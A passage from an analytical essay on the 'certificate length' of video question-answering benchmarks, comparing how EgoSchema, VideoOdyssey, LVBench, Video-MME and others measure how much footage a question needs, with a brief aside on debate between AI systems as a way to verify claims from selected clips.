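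Finally, the theory assumes that a viewer reads each bit correctly. People watching for an event sometimes miss it or lose count. In the visual part of VideoOdyssey, people answered 74.3% of the counting questions correctly, their lowest score among its 14 task types. The question writers also made mistakes. During quality control, He and colleagues corrected the answers to 12 of the 307 counting questions they kept (3.9%) and 15 of the other 1,311 (1.1%). They decline to conclude that counting is inherently more error-prone. That seems reasonable with so few corrections, but the audio-visual part has a similar gap (7 of 81, against 30 of 981).

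### Real clips can support false claims

Certificate complexity doesn't need EgoSchema's restriction to correct answers, because in that setting a wrong answer can't have a certificate. If the true answer for an input is no, no subset of its bits can force a yes, because the input itself contains those bits and its answer is no.

A person who watches clips, though, may draw conclusions about footage she hasn't seen, so real, unedited clips from the shop could make several false claims look true:

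- For "he never enters", 59 minutes of people who aren't him, without the minute in which he walks in.
- For "he enters three times", three of his five entrances.
- For "he first enters at 40:00", that entrance without the one at 12:00.
- For "the mood is relaxed", customers laughing, without the quarrel at the till.

This is harder to do for "he enters", because a real clip of him entering would make the claim true. Somebody would need a clip that the verifier misreads, such as one of another man in the same coat.

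A verifier can partly protect herself by comparing the clips with what the claim requires. To be sure that the man never enters, she needs the full hour of footage or closely spaced glimpses of it. If she receives 20 seconds, she is taking the other 59 minutes and 40 seconds on trust from whoever chose the clips. That may be fine if she has good reason to trust that person, but the clips themselves add very little evidence.

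This comparison doesn't help with claims that normally have short certificates. Suppose the claim is that a team scored in a football match. If it is true, a ten-second clip may be enough to show the ball crossing the line and the referee pointing to the centre spot. But if the referee gave the goal and cancelled it a minute later after a video review, a similar clip would look just as convincing. The verifier would have to see the minute after the clip to find out that the claim is false, and nothing in the clip indicates that she should. So a benchmark with short certificates for its correct answers can still have wrong answers that are easy to support with selected clips.

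### An opponent with a refuting clip

The verifier is in a better position if somebody else has an incentive to prove the claim wrong. If one model claims that the man never enters, a second model can search the hour for an entrance. If it finds one, the verifier only has to watch 5 seconds.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a general version of this in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In an early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two competing agents chose them. This is loosely similar to a verifier who sees only selected clips, though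 a digit is far simpler than an hour of video.

Debate can make an exact count much quicker to check. Suppose the rules require a model that claims three entrances to show all three. If there are only two, it can't show a third, and if there are four or more, its opponent can show another. The verifier therefore watches at most four entrances, or 20 seconds, instead of the whole hour. She may need to watch a little more if the models disagree about whether a clip shows the man. Debate helps less with the claim "the mood is relaxed". The opponent can show the quarrel and the first model can answer with the laughter, but the verifier still has to decide how much each matters.

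If the claim is true, the opponent has no refuting clip to show, and the verifier has to decide how much to infer from not seeing one. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the man enters at some point. If the opponent would find an entrance 95% of the time when there is one, and it shows nothing, that chance falls to about 5%.

But a model that receives 128 evenly spaced frames of the hour gets one every 28 seconds, so it has only about an 18% chance of getting a frame from a given 5-second entrance. If the man enters at most once, silence from such an opponent would lower the verifier's estimate of the probability that he enters from 50% to about 45%. Using two copies of the same model could be worse. He and colleagues, for example, choose frames by a fixed rule, so the same video and number of frames always give the same selection. An opponent with that setup would miss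 exactly the entrances that the first model missed. The verifier saves time only if the opponent searches the video properly.

### Continuous certificate length

Another way to deal with counting is the continuous certificate length proposed by He and colleagues, which is how much video a person must watch without a break to answer a question. Their example is a surveillance video and the question of how many times a man appeared. They argue that a viewer can't rely on the moments when he is visible alone, because she also has to check that he is absent at all other times, which takes unbroken attention.

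They are right about the viewing, but the example doesn't show a flaw in the original definition. A temporal certificate has to convince the verifier, and seeing three appearances can't convince her that there wasn't a fourth. Under a strict reading of the definition, the summed length for an exact count is therefore also close to the whole video. The practice is less clear, because Mangalam and colleagues let annotators judge how to handle facts that need checking in several places. They also told annotators to reject "how many times" questions, so EgoSchema largely avoids the issue.

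The two measures differ when irrelevant footage separates two pieces of evidence. Suppose a question is whether a man wears the same jacket in two scenes, and a 10-second clip of each is enough to answer it, with 50 minutes between them. The summed length is 20 seconds. In the annotation protocol in their appendix, He and colleagues tell annotators to mark the shortest unbroken interval that contains all the necessary evidence. The continuous certificate length is then 50 minutes and 20 seconds, about 150 times as long.

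This goes further than the definition requires, because a person could watch the two clips back to back instead of 50 continuous minutes of video. The protocol measures how far apart the evidence is, which matters if a person or model watches the video from start to finish and must remember the first jacket until the second appears. For a verifier who receives the two clips, 20 seconds is the better figure.

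The continuous length also doesn't separate this easy comparison from a question that requires 50 minutes of close attention, such as how many customers came in during that time. The summed length does, at 20 seconds for the comparison and about 50 minutes for the count.

If $W$ is the shortest unbroken stretch that would convince the verifier, $L$ is the summed length and $T$ is the running time, then

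$$L \le W \le T$$

The first part holds because an unbroken stretch is a set of one clip, so the shortest set can't be longer than the shortest stretch. For "the man never enters", all three are an hour, at least if the verifier watches continuously. The two measures can also come from different evidence. In the earlier example of one 30-second clip and three scattered 5-second clips, $W$ is 30 seconds and $L$ is 15.

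The protocol has no separate rule for counts or claims of absence. Suppose a man appears at minutes 10, 30 and 50 of a 109-minute video. An annotator who treats only his appearances as evidence would mark about 40 minutes, while one who follows the reasoning in the surveillance example would mark the whole video. In the visual part of VideoOdyssey, counting questions have an average continuous certificate length of 31.4 minutes, which is about twice the overall average of 16 minutes but far below the average running time. Some questions cover only part of a video, such as one about how many oat milk lattes were sold in the first hour, and the average doesn't show whether annotators included the empty stretches at either end.

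After annotation, a separate reviewer checked each answer using only the marked interval. This is a good test for a single event, but when the answer is a count over the whole video, the reviewer can't see any appearances outside the interval.

Answer options can also change how much of the video a verifier has to watch. One sample question in VideoOdyssey is which mode of transport is never seen: a bike, a train, a ship or a truck. Without options, she would have to watch the whole video to confirm that no ship appears. If she knows that exactly one option is correct, she only needs to see a bike, a train and a truck to conclude that the answer is the ship. For the question about lattes, the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the correct answer is 6, seeing the six sales rules out the other options, but if it is 3, she has to check the whole hour for a fourth sale.

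The most extreme sample question is about when a flamingo first and last appears. The four options start one second apart, from 2:21 to 2:24 (minutes and seconds), and all end more than two and a quarter hours into the video. Because the starts differ, a verifier who trusts that one option is correct needs only about four seconds of video to identify it. An annotator who marked everything from the bird's first appearance to its last would record about 2 hours and 14 minutes.

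## How people measure certificate length

Every published certificate length is an estimate by someone who watched the footage and decided which clips were enough. These estimates can vary greatly; for the flamingo question, one reading gives about four seconds and another gives more than two hours. So it matters who marked the clips, how much time they had and whether anyone checked the result.

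### EgoSchema's sample of 100 questions

Mangalam and colleagues measured the certificates of 100 randomly chosen EgoSchema questions, each with a three-minute clip, for a total of five hours of video. For each of the other datasets in their comparison, they set a minimum of two hours of human effort and included at least one example of every label if the dataset had labels.

An annotator who stopped at two hours would have had 18 seconds for each of the 400 labels in Kinetics-400. That is probably enough time to see that somebody is skiing, but not to carefully mark the shortest convincing clip. An error of half a second hardly matters when comparing one-second certificates with 100-second ones, but it could easily change the order of two datasets that both have short certificates.

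Sampling error from the choice of questions is a smaller concern, at least for EgoSchema. With a random sample of 100, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 40th to the 61st shortest length. If the lengths were spread evenly between 30 seconds and three minutes, that interval would be about 90 to 120 seconds. The same calculation for the other datasets requires knowing how many examples the annotators measured.

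The largest unknown is how much the figures depend on the annotator. Mangalam and colleagues do not report how closely annotators agreed on certificate length, and they do not describe having a second person watch only the marked clips. If one annotator required six glimpses of a cook's gloves and another required all three minutes, the published results would not show it. Annotators who have watched the whole video also have to imagine what would have convinced them if they had seen less of it. People are often bad at setting aside what they know, so a short clip may look more convincing to them than to a new viewer.

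### What the 30-second filter did to the results

The 100 questions came from the finished benchmark, after annotators had removed questions with short certificates. In the instructions in their paper's supplement, Mangalam and colleagues call the 30-second minimum, summed over separate clips, "a very very important condition". A question that failed any one condition counted as bad, but annotators could answer "maybe" if the fault was small and the team might fix it later.

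A filter like this can change the median a great deal. Suppose that 75 of 100 candidate questions have 10-second certificates and 25 have 100-second ones. The median is 10 seconds before the filter and 100 seconds after it, although nobody has rewritten a question. (These numbers are invented, since the true lengths of the rejected candidates are unknown.)

EgoSchema's certificates also can't be longer than its three-minute clips. If lengths were spread evenly over the permitted range of 30 to 180 seconds, the median would be 105 seconds, close to the reported figure of about 100. The two limits could therefore account for much of that figure. It is still somewhat informative, because the certificates could have bunched just above 30 seconds and evidently didn't.

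The 30-second minimum removed the shortest certificates, but the rule against "how many times" questions removed some of the longest, because an exact count can require nearly the whole clip. That rule appears in the instructions under the heading "Avoid Boring Questions", so it probably wasn't meant to control length.

The median still describes EgoSchema, since the filtered questions are the ones that models have to answer, but it is weaker evidence about the method of writing questions from narrations. The comparison with other datasets is also between questions that people selected for long certificates and questions that mostly were not selected this way.

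The instructions told annotators to expect about 20–25% of the questions to be good, though this could differ from clip to clip. The first round kept about that share. The team may have already tried the task and known what to expect, but annotators may also have adjusted their standards to fit, for example by becoming stricter after accepting half of their first 50 questions. There is no breakdown of rejections by condition, so we don't know how many questions failed because of their length.

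More than 97% of the remaining questions passed the second round, but this is weak evidence that people agree on certificate length. The round covered only questions that had already passed, and people were deciding whether to keep them. Two people could both accept a question while one put its certificate at 35 seconds and the other at 150.

### Marking the length while writing the question

For VideoOdyssey (He et al.), 14 trained annotators marked the continuous certificate length of each question as they wrote it. This is a sensible way to save effort, because the writer already knows where the evidence is. Each annotator narrowed the window of video from both ends until any further cut would remove necessary evidence or leave more than one possible answer.

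A writer knows the evidence she had in mind, but she can miss a shorter clip elsewhere that gives the same answer. The writers also had instructions from He and colleagues to produce as many questions as possible that need long stretches of video. This gave them some reason to mark more footage than a question needed, which is presumably part of why the separate reviewer checked the ends of the marked window for redundant footage.

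The team estimated the lengths for 17 other benchmarks differently. They drew 100 questions at random from each, made sure that the sample included every question type, and spent more than four hours on each benchmark, or more than 2.4 minutes per question. Watching four LVBench videos of average length (68 minutes) would take longer than four hours.

The annotators must therefore have jumped to the likely places, unless they spent far more than four hours. This may be fine, since a person can tell that a question about the whole video needs the whole video without watching all of it, and a question about one named scene may be quick to locate. But an annotator who jumps around can easily miss a second, shorter piece of evidence.

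The comparison in He and colleagues' paper is thus between lengths marked by question writers and lengths estimated by outsiders. Some of the difference between VideoOdyssey and the other benchmarks could therefore come from the procedure, though it is hard to tell whether the outsiders' estimates are too short or too long. An outsider in a hurry might stop at the first clip that seems sufficient, or might mark a wide window to be safe.

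### How closely annotators agree

VideoOdyssey has the most thorough published test of agreement among the benchmarks compared here. It re-annotated all 1,618 visual and 1,062 audio-visual questions and compared the new windows with the old ones in two ways.

One comparison sorted the windows into five classes: under 30 seconds, 30 seconds to 3 minutes, 3 to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and longer. The two windows fell into the same class for 97.8% of the visual questions and 97.9% of the audio-visual ones. Assigning the visual questions to classes at random, in the same proportions, would have produced about 23% agreement. However, the classes are wide, so two windows in the second class can differ in length by a factor of almost six.

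The other comparison used intersection over union (IoU), which is the time that two windows share divided by the time that at least one of them covers. For windows $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one annotator marks 10:00 to 10:16 and another marks 10:02 to 10:18. They share 14 seconds and together cover 18, so the IoU is 0.78. Yet both windows are 16 seconds long, so the annotators agree perfectly about the length. The reverse can't happen, because the shared part is never longer than the shorter window and the combined part is never shorter than the longer one:

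$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(|A|, |B|)}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

Two windows with a high IoU must therefore be similar in length, but windows with a low IoU may or may not be. VideoOdyssey's mean IoU was 0.932 for visual questions and 0.922 for audio-visual ones, so on average the shorter window was at least 92% as long as the longer one.

The median IoU was 1.0, so at least half of the pairs matched exactly. That is surprisingly good for people marking the start and end of events by hand. They may have worked in whole seconds. He and colleagues call the second annotation independent, but they don't say who did it or whether these people could see the first windows.

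This matters because people seem to leave an existing window alone. In the original quality control, reviewers who could see the windows adjusted 12 of them in the visual part, and 6 of those changes moved a question to another class. The second annotation put 35 visual questions in a different class. Thirty of these were at the boundary between two classes, so many of the differences were probably too small for a reviewer to bother correcting. Still, a low number of corrections doesn't show that people who start from scratch would agree closely.

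Agreement also can't show that a shared convention is right, such as marking a counting question only from the first appearance to the last.

### Evidence spans

Other teams mark evidence spans to test whether a model finds the right part of the video. Liu and colleagues group CG-Bench, which has about 12,000 questions, with benchmarks that typically score the intervals or clues a model predicts. The spans don't have to be very tight for this purpose. *VideoZeroBench*, for example, accepts a prediction if its IoU with the marked evidence is above 0.3, so a 33-second span that contains a 10-second event passes.

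*VideoZeroBench* has 500 questions about 138 videos that average 11 minutes. Its annotators marked time intervals only where a question clearly belonged to one or more distinct parts of the video, so 58 questions have no intervals. Some of those presumably concern the whole video. If so, an average over the marked intervals would leave out some of the questions that need the most viewing.

The annotators also recorded a "minimal evidence span" for every question, meaning the shortest coverage needed to answer it. This is close to certificate length in spirit, but it is a class and not a number of seconds:

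- 216 questions need a single frame.
- 155 need continuous viewing of less than 15 seconds.
- 129 need longer viewing, or evidence from parts of the video that lie far apart.

The last class includes both questions that need two glimpses ten minutes apart and questions that need five minutes of close attention. The summed length is a fraction of a second for the first kind and 300 seconds for the second.

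Reviewers who had not written a question rewatched the whole video and checked that the marked evidence was enough to answer it. This could fit into a verification round of three to five minutes if a reviewer watched each video once and then checked all of its questions. The average video is longer than that, but with 3.6 questions per video, the viewing would take about three minutes per question.

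A separate study on 50 of the questions gives some indirect evidence of how consistently people find the same spans. Participants had to locate the evidence themselves, and their spans had an average IoU of 74.2% with the annotators' spans. This is well below the figures for VideoOdyssey, but the task was harder, and the average includes questions that participants answered wrongly. A high IoU is also harder to reach for short events. If a participant marks both the start and end of a 5-second event 0.75 seconds late, the IoU falls to 74%.

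Liu and colleagues report an IoU of 0.83 between annotators for VES-Bench. The intervals average 16.2 seconds, and two intervals of that length offset by about 1.5 seconds would have the same IoU.

### The leave-one-out test

For VES-Bench, language models proposed questions and video intervals, and annotators corrected the start and end times. VES-Bench keeps a question only if a person and a vision-language model both judge that the answer can't be determined when any one of the intervals is missing. Smaller sets of intervals don't need testing if removing more video never makes the correct answer easier to confirm. Under that assumption, a question with four intervals needs only four tests, each leaving out one interval, to rule out all 15 incomplete selections, including the empty one.

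This stage reduced the candidates from about 820 to about 700. The person and the model agreed in 91.3% of cases. If that figure refers to whole questions, two judges who passed questions at random at the same high rate would have agreed about 75% of the time. The model is also useful because it can start afresh each time, whereas the person may well have watched all the intervals in the previous stage and then has to ignore what she knows.

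The test works well for ordering questions. If the options differ in where they place event C, a viewer who has not seen C cannot tell which option is correct.

Removing one interval is a less informative test for counts. Suppose a doorbell rings three times and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5. With one ring removed, a viewer sees two rings and can't exclude any option, so the question passes. But even with all three, she can exclude only 2, unless she also knows that the intervals include every ring. Liu and colleagues define the evidence for a count as the list of all occurrences, so a viewer who trusts the list can count the clips. A viewer who doesn't trust it has to watch the rest of the video, which makes the certificate far longer than the listed intervals.

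For half of VES-Bench, the summed length of the intervals is therefore a poor estimate of certificate length. This is not a serious flaw in the benchmark, which is meant to test whether a model saw every event it had to count.

### Sufficient, necessary and shortest

The procedures test different halves of "necessary and sufficient":

| Benchmark | Are the clips sufficient? | Is every part necessary? |
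|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | The annotator's judgment | The annotator's judgment |
| VideoOdyssey | A reviewer checks the answer from the window alone | The annotator trims both ends, but footage in the middle stays |
| VideoZeroBench | Reviewers judge this after rewatching the video | Reviewers remove evidence that seems redundant |
| VES-Bench | No separate test of the full set | A person and a model test each interval |

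A test of sufficiency gives an upper limit on the certificate's length, because the certificate is the shortest sufficient set. A test of necessity alone gives no limit in either direction. A long conversation can pass it even though a short caption elsewhere would suffice, and a set of three doorbell rings can pass it even though the set may be much too short to verify the claim.

None of the four procedures establishes that a set is the shortest, and Liu and colleagues explicitly don't guarantee it. Proving it would usually require searching the whole video for alternatives. An easier improvement would be to have several people mark clips independently, check each set with a new viewer who sees nothing else, and keep the shortest set that passes. Averaging the sets' lengths would be a mistake, since one annotator who finds the caption has a better estimate than three who mark the conversation.

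Even a partial check takes a lot of time. Each VES-Bench annotator took an average of 13.8 minutes per question to verify the intervals and run the leave-one-out test, for videos that last about seven minutes. With two annotators per question, 100 questions would take 46 hours of annotator time.

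## How much viewing benchmarks labelled "long" require

More than half of the questions in LVBench refer to less than 30 seconds of video, although its videos average 68 minutes. EgoSchema's clips last only three minutes, but its median certificate is about 100 seconds, so a typical EgoSchema question requires more viewing than a typical LVBench question.

Mangalam and colleagues surveyed 15 datasets in 2023 and noticed that video length and certificate length are only loosely connected. (Their printed list includes NExT-QA twice, so it names only 14.) The tasks ranged from naming an action to answering questions. EgoSchema had the longest certificates, 5.7 times as long as those of the second-place dataset, LVU. LVU is about classifying relationships, and its certificates were about 18 seconds long.

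Mangalam and colleagues give two different figures for the remaining datasets. In the abstract and the results, EgoSchema's certificates are 10 to 100 times as long as the others, but in the list of contributions and the conclusion they are 25 to 100 times as long. The third-longest certificates would therefore be about 10 seconds or about 4 seconds long. EgoSchema's are the longest either way, but the discrepancy affects whether any third dataset counts as "long-form", which their scale puts at around 10 seconds.

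EgoSchema describes certificate length as "quite weakly correlated" with clip length, and attributes this to leaving out the search for the relevant footage. That choice makes a weak correlation possible but doesn't fully explain it. If every question were about the whole video, longer videos would have longer certificates even with the search left out. The correlation is also weak because people write questions about small parts of long videos.

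### Estimates for newer benchmarks

He and colleagues estimated the average continuous certificate length of 17 newer benchmarks from samples of 100 questions each. Here are nine of the benchmarks in their comparison, including their own:

| Benchmark | Average video (minutes) | Average continuous certificate length (minutes) | Share of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 7.88 | 0.7 | 9% |
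| Video-MMMU | 8.44 | 3.6 | 43% |
| MLVU | 15.50 | 5.0 | 32% |
| Video-MME | 16.97 | 6.0 | 35% |
| CG-Bench | 27.07 | 0.3 | 1% |
| LVOmniBench | 34.50 | 0.8 | 2% |
| InfiniBench | 52.59 | 3.4 | 6% |
| LVBench | 68.35 | 4.1 | 6% |
| VideoOdyssey (visual part) | 109.00 | 16.0 | 15% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. It is a rough version of the certificate share, because it uses continuous lengths and divides one average by another.

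VideoOdyssey has by far the longest certificates, but three of the other benchmarks require a larger share of the video. CG-Bench's videos are more than three times as long as LongVideoBench's, but its certificates are less than half as long. Across the eight earlier visual benchmarks that He and colleagues list as "long", the correlation between video length and certificate length is only about 0.22, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding VideoOdyssey, whose builders set out to write questions that need long viewing, raises it to 0.78, so the strong correlation depends on that one benchmark.

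He et al. say that VideoOdyssey's visual questions have certificates 4 times as long as those of existing benchmarks, and its audio-visual questions 16 times. These figures are relative to LVBench and LVOmniBench, the benchmarks with the longest *videos*. The factors are about 2.7 and 5 relative to Video-MME and Video-MME-v2, the existing benchmarks with the longest certificates in each group.

EgoSchema's figure doesn't belong in this table because it is a median of summed lengths, while the table gives averages of unbroken ones. An unbroken stretch is never shorter than the summed certificate, so the average summed lengths for CG-Bench, LongVideoBench and LVOmniBench should be at most 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 minutes, below EgoSchema's median of about 1.7 minutes. Their medians are probably lower still, since a few long certificates can pull an average well above the median. LVBench's average of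 4.1 minutes doesn't show that its questions require more viewing than EgoSchema's, because it may include a lot of irrelevant footage between pieces of evidence.

### A few long questions raise the average

LVBench gives a time reference for each question, which marks the part of the video needed to answer it. *Keep It Simple* sorts 1,534 of its questions by the length of that part:

- 59.6% refer to less than 30 seconds, with an average of 8 seconds.
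- 27.1% refer to between 30 seconds and 5 minutes, with an average of 1 minute 33 seconds.
- 13.3% refer to more than 5 minutes, with an average of 44 minutes 52 seconds.

The average over all of these is about 6.5 minutes, and the smallest group contributes 92% of it. Probably no question needs close to 6.5 minutes, except perhaps those at the shorter end of that group.

This also makes the average hard to estimate from a small sample. For 100 randomly chosen questions, the standard error would be at least 1.5 minutes, so the gap between 6.5 minutes and the 4.1 minutes estimated by He and colleagues could be due to chance.

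VideoOdyssey has a similar spread. Of its 1,618 visual questions, 539 have a continuous certificate length under 30 seconds, and another 382 are under 3 minutes. Together these make up 57% of the questions, so the median is below 3 minutes, although the average is 16 minutes. The 137 questions that need more than an hour contribute at least 5 of those 16 minutes. Overall accuracy on VideoOdyssey therefore mostly reflects questions that need less than 3 minutes of viewing, even though the benchmark contains many that need much more.

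### Video-MME's own figures

The paper that introduced Video-MME, *Video-MME* (2024), reports median certificate lengths of 26.0 seconds for its short videos, 164.7 seconds for its medium ones and 890.7 seconds for its long ones. The last figure is almost 15 minutes, or about nine times EgoSchema's median. The averages are as follows, where those for the long videos are the ones *Keep It Simple* cites from the benchmark's own analysis:

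| Subset | Average video | Average certificate length | Certificate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 82.5 seconds | 28.8 seconds | 35% |
| Medium | 562.7 seconds | 160.0 seconds | 28% |
| Long | 39.8 minutes | 16.1 minutes | 40% |

The average of 16.1 minutes is consistent with the 6.0 minutes that He and colleagues estimated for Video-MME as a whole, because only 300 of its 900 videos are in the long subset. Each video has three questions, so if the other 600 videos are split equally between the other two subsets, the overall average is (28.8 + 160.0 + 966) / 3 = 385 seconds, or 6.4 minutes.

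The continuous average should be the larger of the two, but a small difference the other way isn't surprising with a sample of 100 questions and different annotators.

Within Video-MME, longer videos have longer certificates. The average video in the long subset is 29 times as long as in the short subset, and the average certificate is 34 times as long. Video length and certificate length can therefore be strongly correlated within a benchmark whose questions are similar in kind at every length, even though the correlation between benchmarks is weak.

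The median question about a long Video-MME video requires almost 15 minutes of viewing, compared with less than 30 seconds for the median LVBench question, even though LVBench's videos are longer. Some of this difference could come from how annotators handled broad questions. One of the most common question types in Video-MME's long subset is "information synopsis", which includes questions such as what the main idea of the video is. For such a question, one annotator might mark the whole video while another marks only the introduction.

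### Why long videos attract short questions

Annotation effort probably explains much of this. Watching every marked stretch once would take one person about 430 hours for VideoOdyssey's 1,618 visual questions and about 60 hours for CG-Bench's 12,129 questions. A team with a fixed budget can therefore write and check far more questions if each one concerns only a few seconds of video, and a larger question set gives more precise accuracy scores.

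Effort doesn't explain every case, though. *LongVideoBench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) required annotators to watch each video in full before writing anything. It collected three questions for each video in the longest group, where videos run from 15 to 60 minutes and average about 23. The annotators had already spent about 8 minutes of viewing per question, and could have asked about the whole video without watching it again.

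Wu and colleagues wrote narrow questions because their task called for details such as objects, events and attributes, "rather than a summary or topic overview". Each question describes one or more moments, then asks about them. For example, one describes a woman in a red top with a black backpack and asks what has changed about the backpack when she comes down from a hill with tall rocks. About half of the questions (3,204 of 6,678) concern a single moment, and the rest relate several moments. The descriptions make the questions long (44 words on average), even though the evidence is short.

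LongVideoBench's builders thought that finding details was a large part of what makes long videos hard, so the benchmark doesn't fit very well with He and colleagues' description of short questions as a compromise by overloaded annotators.

### Different questions about the same videos

Question design can change how much viewing is required even when the videos stay the same. *VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of 1,000 questions about the same 100 action videos, all less than a minute long. The median length of the evidence was 3.00 seconds in one set and 0.90 seconds in the other.

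The first set includes broad questions about who did something, where it happened and how it turned out. In the second set, the answer options had to agree on what happened before and after an action and differ only in the middle, for instance in which limb made contact or in which direction it moved. In one question, a viewer has to tell whether a right-hand rod moves up before or after a left-hand rod moves down. The marked evidence for that question lasts 0.48 seconds.

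The difference is large, more than threefold on identical footage, and the instructions for the questions seem like the obvious cause. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the two sets also differ in their audio conditions, and for the second set a model proposed both the questions and the evidence intervals before people reviewed them.

Certificate lengths range more widely in VideoOdyssey, which has 100 long videos. The average continuous certificate length is 1.3 minutes for captioning questions, which ask for a description of a particular scene, and 32.3 minutes for questions about the order of events. One of the ordering questions asks for the order in which four students appear for the last time, so a viewer must check that none of them returns later.

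The mix of question types therefore affects a benchmark's average a good deal. Without its 307 counting questions, VideoOdyssey's visual average would fall from 16.0 minutes to 12.4.

Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to VideoACE in *LF-VideoQA* and wrote questions whose evidence is spread over a film. The benchmark has 6,327 questions about what characters in 94 recent films know and believe. One question about *Deadpool & Wolverine* is how Logan's trust in Wade has changed since Wade recruited him. Early on, Wade promises that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world. He later admits that he isn't sure, and near the end Logan sees the agency decline to do it. The answer has to cover 83 minutes of the film, and no single scene contains both the false belief and its correction.

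On average, a question in LF-VideoQA draws on 4.2 scenes that span 23 minutes. The span runs from the earliest scene to the latest, so it is closer to a continuous certificate length than to a summed one. The films' scenes last about 56 seconds on average (182 hours divided by 11,712 scenes), so the scenes for a typical question total roughly 4 minutes. In a 112-minute film, those scenes take up about 4% of the running time, while the span takes up 21%. The cited scenes may be longer than average, but they would have to be much longer to close that gap.

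Here too, the span depends more on the type of question than on the film. Questions about how a character interprets something they are told span an average of 4 minutes, compared with 68 minutes for questions about what a character learns over the whole film and how they learn it.

Shaar and colleagues avoided much of the annotation effort by working from screenplays. A language model recorded what each character saw, heard and believed in each scene, and another wrote questions from those records, so nobody had to keep two hours of film in mind. This method leaves some doubt about whether the cited scenes contain enough evidence. Two people checked 494 claims from the reference answers, and both judged the cited scenes sufficient for only 75.5%. For at least some of the rest, a verifier would need to see more of the film.

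### Testing search and testing sustained viewing

A question about a long video can be demanding in at least three ways, and the summed and unbroken lengths together separate them:

| What the viewer has to do | Summed length | Unbroken length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one moment | Short | Short | What Abby pointed out on the map |
| Find several distant moments and connect them | Short | Long | How Logan's trust in Wade changed |
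| Watch throughout | Long | Long | How many customers came in during an hour |

CG-Bench and LVOmniBench mostly test search, since their videos last around half an hour but the evidence averages less than a minute. EgoSchema mostly tests viewing, because its clips are too short for search to be very difficult. LF-VideoQA's whole-film questions test whether a model can connect distant scenes. LVBench and VideoOdyssey mix these types of question, so a single score on either could come from a model that is good at search but poor at viewing.

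Search is worth testing partly because it is hard. Wu and colleagues point out that models often have trouble extracting specific details from long inputs, and more so as the inputs grow. They also report that additional frames helped Gemini 1.5 Pro much more on LongVideoBench's longer videos than on EgoSchema, even though EgoSchema has longer certificates. Short evidence can also be hard to interpret, as with the two rods in VideoACE.

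Search is also likely to be a common use. *Keep It Simple* predicts that as recordings grow to days, a smaller share of each video will be relevant, and tasks will shift from summarising towards finding isolated pieces of information. EgoLifeQA, one of the benchmarks it uses, has first-person recordings that average 44.3 hours. Somebody who wears a camera all week will probably ask where they left their keys more often than they ask for a summary of the week.

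The prediction seems right for questions about single events. It doesn't hold for claims of absence or exact counts, which need the whole recording, however long it is. In Video-MME, which has many summary questions, the share of the video needed was slightly higher for long videos than for short ones.

The case for testing sustained viewing is that some questions, such as whether a cook wore gloves the whole time, give a system no particular moment to search for. A system that retrieves a few promising clips can do very well on CG-Bench without being able to answer such questions. Shaar and colleagues make the related argument that, in films, putting many moments together is harder than finding any one of them.

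But these questions are harder to build a good benchmark from. They take more work to check, so there are usually fewer of them, and their certificate lengths depend more on annotators' conventions. It would also help if builders reported both summed and unbroken lengths, to show how often a long unbroken length comes from short clips that lie far apart. For Video-MME, the two averages are close, at 6.4 minutes summed and 6.0 unbroken, which suggests that its long certificates are mostly footage that annotators thought a viewer had to watch, with few long gaps.

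## How few frames models need to answer the same questions

A person needs about 100 seconds of video to verify the answer to a typical EgoSchema question, but in a 2024 experiment, a model needed an average of only 1.6 frames to answer one. The experiment is in an appendix to *Neptune*, the paper that introduced a benchmark of 3,268 questions about videos that average 2.5 minutes. *Neptune* replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading Google model at the time, so that the certificate wouldn't depend on an annotator's time or judgment.

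### The model-based certificate

The Neptune team took 129 questions from each of the two benchmarks and did the following for each one:

1. They gave the model the question, the options and frames from a clip at the centre of the video.
2. One run of the model picked an option, and two more runs with different random seeds checked that a correct pick wasn't luck.
3. If the model was wrong, they tried longer clips and higher frame rates.
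4. They stopped at the first correct answer and recorded the number of frames and the length of the clip.

| | EgoSchema | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of frames | 1.6 | 5.39 |
| Mean clip length | 9.07 seconds | 21.22 seconds |
| Mean effort score | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The effort score is the largest number of frames that led to a wrong answer, divided by the smallest number that led to a correct one. It depends heavily on how much the number of frames changes between attempts. If the number doubles each time, a question that needs 2 frames and one that needs 64 both score 0.5, so the frame counts are more informative than the score.

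Every question takes at least one frame in this procedure, so a mean of 1.6 implies that at least 40% of the EgoSchema questions took exactly one. The clips were also short, at about 5% of a three-minute video. This is surprising because a centred clip must be long to reach evidence near either end of the video. If the only evidence were in the last ten seconds, the clip would have to be more than 160 seconds long.

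The two extra runs guard against lucky guesses, since three independent random picks among five options would all be right only 1 time in 125. But if the wording hints at the answer, three runs of one model will probably follow the same clue. A question that the model could answer without any video therefore counts as needing one frame. *Neptune* also doesn't state how its means account for questions that the model never got right.

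### Why 1.6 frames and 100 seconds can both be right

This is partly because a single frame is likely to show some of the evidence if the evidence fills much of the video. The probability that a randomly chosen frame falls inside the certificate equals the certificate share. For a typical EgoSchema question, this is 100/180, or 56%. For an average moment in MAD, the dataset of films, it is about 1 in 1,600.

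A long certificate can therefore make it easier for a model to answer from few frames. In the earlier example of the man with the guitar, many frames would show him playing, and a model that sees one of them will probably pick the option about the guitar. A person needs far more of the clip to confirm that playing is his *primary* activity.

The model also has to meet a lower standard than the verifier, because it only needs to give the correct option the highest probability. Suppose that after one frame, a model gives the guitar option a probability of 40% and each of the other four 15%. It picks the guitar, and the benchmark counts the answer as correct. A verifier with the same probabilities would still think the guitar was 60% likely to be wrong, and would ask to see more. With five options, the highest probability can be just over 20%, far below any sensible threshold for being convinced.

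### Guessing, answering and verifying

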